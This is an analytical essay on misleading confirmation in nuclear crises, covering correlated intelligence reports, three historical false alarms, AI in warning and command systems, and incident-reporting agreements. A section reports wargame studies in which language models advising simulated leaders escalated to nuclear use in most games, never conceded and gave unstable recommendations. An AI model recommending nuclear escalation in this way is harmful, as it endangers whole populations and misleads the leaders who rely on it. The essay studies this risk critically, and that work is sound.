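Leaders often become confident because several reports agree. Suppose a leader thinks it equally likely that an opponent has or hasn't moved missiles to a forward base, which is odds of 1 to 1. Five reports then say that the missiles are there, and each report is four times likelier if this is true than if it is false. If the reports are independent, each one multiplies the odds by four:

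1 × 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1, or 99.9 per cent

If all five reports draw on the same database entry, they count as only one report. The odds that the base is occupied are then only 4 to 1, which leaves a one-in-five chance that it is empty.

Even a small chance that the reports share a source makes them much weaker evidence. Suppose each report has an 80 per cent chance of appearing if the missiles are there and a 20 per cent chance if they aren't. If all five reports are independent, the odds are 1,024 to 1. If the adviser thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that they all came from one database, and a nine-in-ten chance that they are independent, the odds fall to about 18 to 1.

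Counting copies as independent reports also makes leaders dismiss good evidence. Suppose a new satellite photograph, which isn't in the database, shows an empty base, and such photographs are right 95 per cent of the time. The photograph divides the odds of missiles by 19. A leader who correctly started from odds of 4 to 1 would now put the chance of missiles at 17 per cent, while one who counted the copies and started from 1,024 to 1 would still put it at 98 per cent.

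An adviser should therefore ask how many of these reports would change if this one database were wrong. To answer, staff have to trace each report to the original observation and check when it was made. They should do this for their most-used sources before a crisis, because Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that recommendations from AI decision-support systems are hard to verify independently under time pressure.

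The probability also depends on the starting odds. Even odds may suit a crisis in which the opponent is already mobilising, but not an unexpected warning. If the leader starts from one chance in 10,000, five independent reports of this strength raise the probability to only about 9 per cent.

### Three false nuclear alarms

Nuclear warning systems have produced false confirmation of this kind. On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a Soviet attack got into the live displays of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America. The screens showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, according to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memo to President Carter in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

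NORAD's computers sent the warning to other headquarters automatically, but some of those headquarters also received data directly from the satellites and radars. Within 60 seconds, officers there noticed that the sensors were working normally and showed no attack. A conference of senior officers declared the warning false in less than six minutes. By then, fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. NORAD later built a separate test site so that engineers no longer had to test software on the live system, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

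The second case began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. A display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US bombers and land-based nuclear missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) traces the false alert to a faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment. NORAD constantly sent test messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip randomly replaced some zeros with twos.

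All the false data came over the circuits from NORAD, while the direct feeds from the sensors showed nothing. The numbers at SAC and the Pentagon also differed from each other and followed no sensible pattern. Three days later, NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for its cause, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

NORAD then removed missile counts from the test message and installed a display of what it was sending to others. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds before alerting crews. The Joint Chiefs of Staff went further, according to a declassified military history held by the National Security Archive, and ordered that no forces move or go on higher alert because of computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat.

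The third alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches to a bunker south of Moscow. Tensions were high as the United States prepared to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). The officer in command, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. He later said his main reason was that a real American attack would have used far more than five missiles (Physics Today, *nuclear false alarm*). He also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual.

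Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* attributes the alarm to sunlight reflected from cloud tops, and reports that programmers later rewrote the software to filter out such reflections. The evidence is weaker than for the American cases because it comes largely from Petrov's recollections, which became public only in the 1990s. The radars were also a slower check than in the American cases, because they could detect missiles only minutes after the satellites could. At first, therefore, the lack of radar detections was little evidence of a false alarm, and Petrov had to rely on a guess about American plans.

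In all three cases, the useful check was a sensor whose data did not pass through the faulty part. The American system was designed to provide this check, using satellites to detect the heat of a launch and radars to track the missile. A platform that combines all sensors into one picture could remove the check if headquarters stop receiving the separate feeds. Leaders should ask whether someone at each command centre can still see the raw data.

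Officials disagreed about how dangerous the American alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war. GAO wrote that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis", and testified in 1985 that US forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators are probably right that a launch was not close, since officers dismissed each alarm within minutes. But the same officers were used to false indications. In the 18 months to June 1980, they held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, and none of the detections was an attack.

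This practice could also have hurt them. Hart and Goldwater noticed confusion at the command posts after the June alarm and asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of false data. An enemy able to corrupt a data feed might send false data before attacking. Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor whose work is cited in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), argues that a Soviet missile test or a political crisis at the same moment could have led officers to launch bombers.

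### AI in nuclear warning and command today

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have pledged in varying terms that only people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Under these pledges, an AI system could still filter the sensor data, estimate the opponent's intentions or rank the options before a human decides.

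Very little is public about whether any state uses AI this way. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for linking all its sensors and forces relies on AI to make sense of incoming data. Fujimoto and Benz point out that one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and communications. This gives planners a reason to check whether a fault in the conventional network could reach the nuclear one, though it doesn't show that AI now analyses nuclear warnings.

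Automation in nuclear command is older than today's AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for retaliating if Soviet leaders were dead or out of contact. A few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the nuclear missiles. These officers were formally in control, but they would have had almost no independent information.

### Whether dependence invites an early attack

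An attack on an opponent's data centres, satellites and networks gains most when the opponent's forces work much better with them than without them. A staff cell that would drop from 100 decisions a day to 40 without these systems is therefore a more tempting target than one that would drop from 90 to 70. The attack also gains more at the start of a war, before the opponent has moved its data and practised working without the systems. The defender's leaders, if they expect to lose their satellites in the first hour, may want to attack while they still have them.

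Chinese military writers take the idea seriously. Jeffrey Engstrom's *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (2018), a RAND study of Chinese military publications, describes a theory in which war is a contest between whole systems of forces, and one side can win by paralysing the other's system without destroying most of its units. The targets include the opponent's flow of information, its command posts and sensors, the links between them, and the tempo of its decisions. AI platforms perform several of these functions at once.

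Such writing describes how to fight a war, so it is weak evidence that China's leaders would start one to exploit an opponent's dependence. US forces also attacked command systems on a large scale in Iran, so the tactic isn't specifically Chinese. Sabotage is also possible in peacetime. Fujimoto and Benz cite a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt.

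An attacker has several reasons to hold back. It can't be sure of finding every backup. If any one of four separate sites can carry the essential work, and each attack has an independent 80 per cent chance of success, the attacker has only a 41 per cent chance of stopping that work. Iran hit commercial data centres in the Gulf on the second day of the war, yet the US bombing continued for weeks.

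An attacker also risks retaliation in kind, and may depend on similar networks itself. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a review of Chinese-language journal articles, found that Chinese defence experts worry about their own military's data, networks and testing. China has probably fixed some of these problems since, but if its network were more capable, China would also lose more from retaliation against it.

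Retaliation could go beyond computers. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), the nuclear-policy scholar James Acton argues that some satellites and communication systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An attacker might disable one to win a conventional battle, and the defender might mistake this for preparation for a nuclear strike. This danger should discourage a careful attacker, but it makes the consequences worse if the attacker misjudges.

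Dependence on AI seems more likely to determine what an enemy attacks first than whether it starts a war. The risk is highest when both sides already expect to fight. Backups reduce the risk only if the opponent knows they exist.

### Language models in simulated crises

A leader may also ask an AI model what to do. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose choice it was knew this was an accident.

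At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the nuclear threats and strikes. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline, but in all of its games with one. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice an accident turned GPT-5.2's already extreme choice into all-out war.

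The game probably encouraged escalation, because it had winners and losers, fictional states, and a leader whom the instructions described as risk-tolerant. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the effect of time pressure can't be fully separated from the effects of other features of those scenarios. The results are a useful warning that a model can seem restrained in one test and behave very differently in another.

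Jensen and colleagues tested more models with a simpler task. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation, and eight models chose a recommendation from a fixed list for each. Each model answered every version of a question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of responses, and using them in less than 2 per cent.

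The same model often changed its answer when asked the same question again. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model switched between nuclear and non-nuclear options. An adviser who asks only once would not notice this. Staff can ask the same question several times, with the options in a different order, and report how much the answers vary. However, a consistent model isn't necessarily cautious. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

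The models' choices also varied by country, with a nuclear option chosen in 31 per cent of responses when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and multiple-choice questions leave out much of what leaders do in a crisis, such as calling an ally or asking for more information.

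Simple changes to a model's settings or instructions may reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter ran a 14-day wargame in which one small model played eight countries. Lowering the setting that controls randomness cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent, and asking the model to consider de-escalation before it acted cut it by 57 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

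The result comes from one model, with ten runs per setting. The experiment didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave up everything would also score well. If a short instruction can make a model calmer, another could make it more aggressive, so leaders should know who wrote the instructions.

None of these experiments tested a human leader with an AI adviser, which is the more likely arrangement. West Point cadets resisted wrong AI advice better than the public did, but Kahn and colleagues caution that some risks come from decisions at the top of military organisations rather than from operator bias. Until researchers test real decision-makers, leaders have little reason to treat a model's recommendations in a crisis as more than options to consider.

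### Candour and secrecy

Leaders can't correct a false belief about their systems unless somebody reports the weaknesses, but an enemy who reads the same report learns where to attack. DOT&E's *FY19 Cybersecurity* handled this by publishing the general findings and keeping the details classified. It stated that critical missions were at high risk of disruption from cyberattack, and that tests with unrealistically weak attackers may leave "a false sense of confidence". DOT&E also took part in classified assessments of nuclear command systems, and the Pentagon's top leaders received the results.

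The same division makes sense for AI. The public and allies can know that a platform has failed a test and that a backup exists, but where the backup is, how many decisions a cell can make without AI, and which attack worked should stay secret. The leader should receive the bad figures directly, with the date of the last test, because staff at each level have a reason to soften them. After the June 1980 alarms, Brown warned Carter directly that another malfunction might someday cause another false alert.

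Secrecy can also frighten the opponent. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He worried most about press reports that top American leaders had not been informed at the time. Washington replied that the Soviet message was inaccurate and unacceptable, and Moscow answered that this reply was not satisfactory. A factual account of the sensor checks might have reassured the Soviets without revealing much.

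### Agreements on AI incidents

The two governments already had a 1976 agreement on messages about nuclear incidents, called NUCFLASH. *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022) published the text for the first time. The exchange with Brezhnev suggests that a channel isn't enough if the two sides use it to argue.

Limits on military AI would be harder to verify than limits on missiles. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned missile or a permitted one that looked the same. Fujimoto and Benz point out that no comparable measurement can show what an AI system will do. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads also expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz therefore see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through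 openness and cooperation instead of fixed limits.

An agreement to report AI incidents would be one such measure. If a false target or a corrupted map caused aircraft to take off, the government would tell the other side within minutes which forces had moved by mistake and when they would return. Because a state could call a deliberate move an accident, the government should promise something that the other side can check with its own satellites or radar, such as the aircraft turning back.
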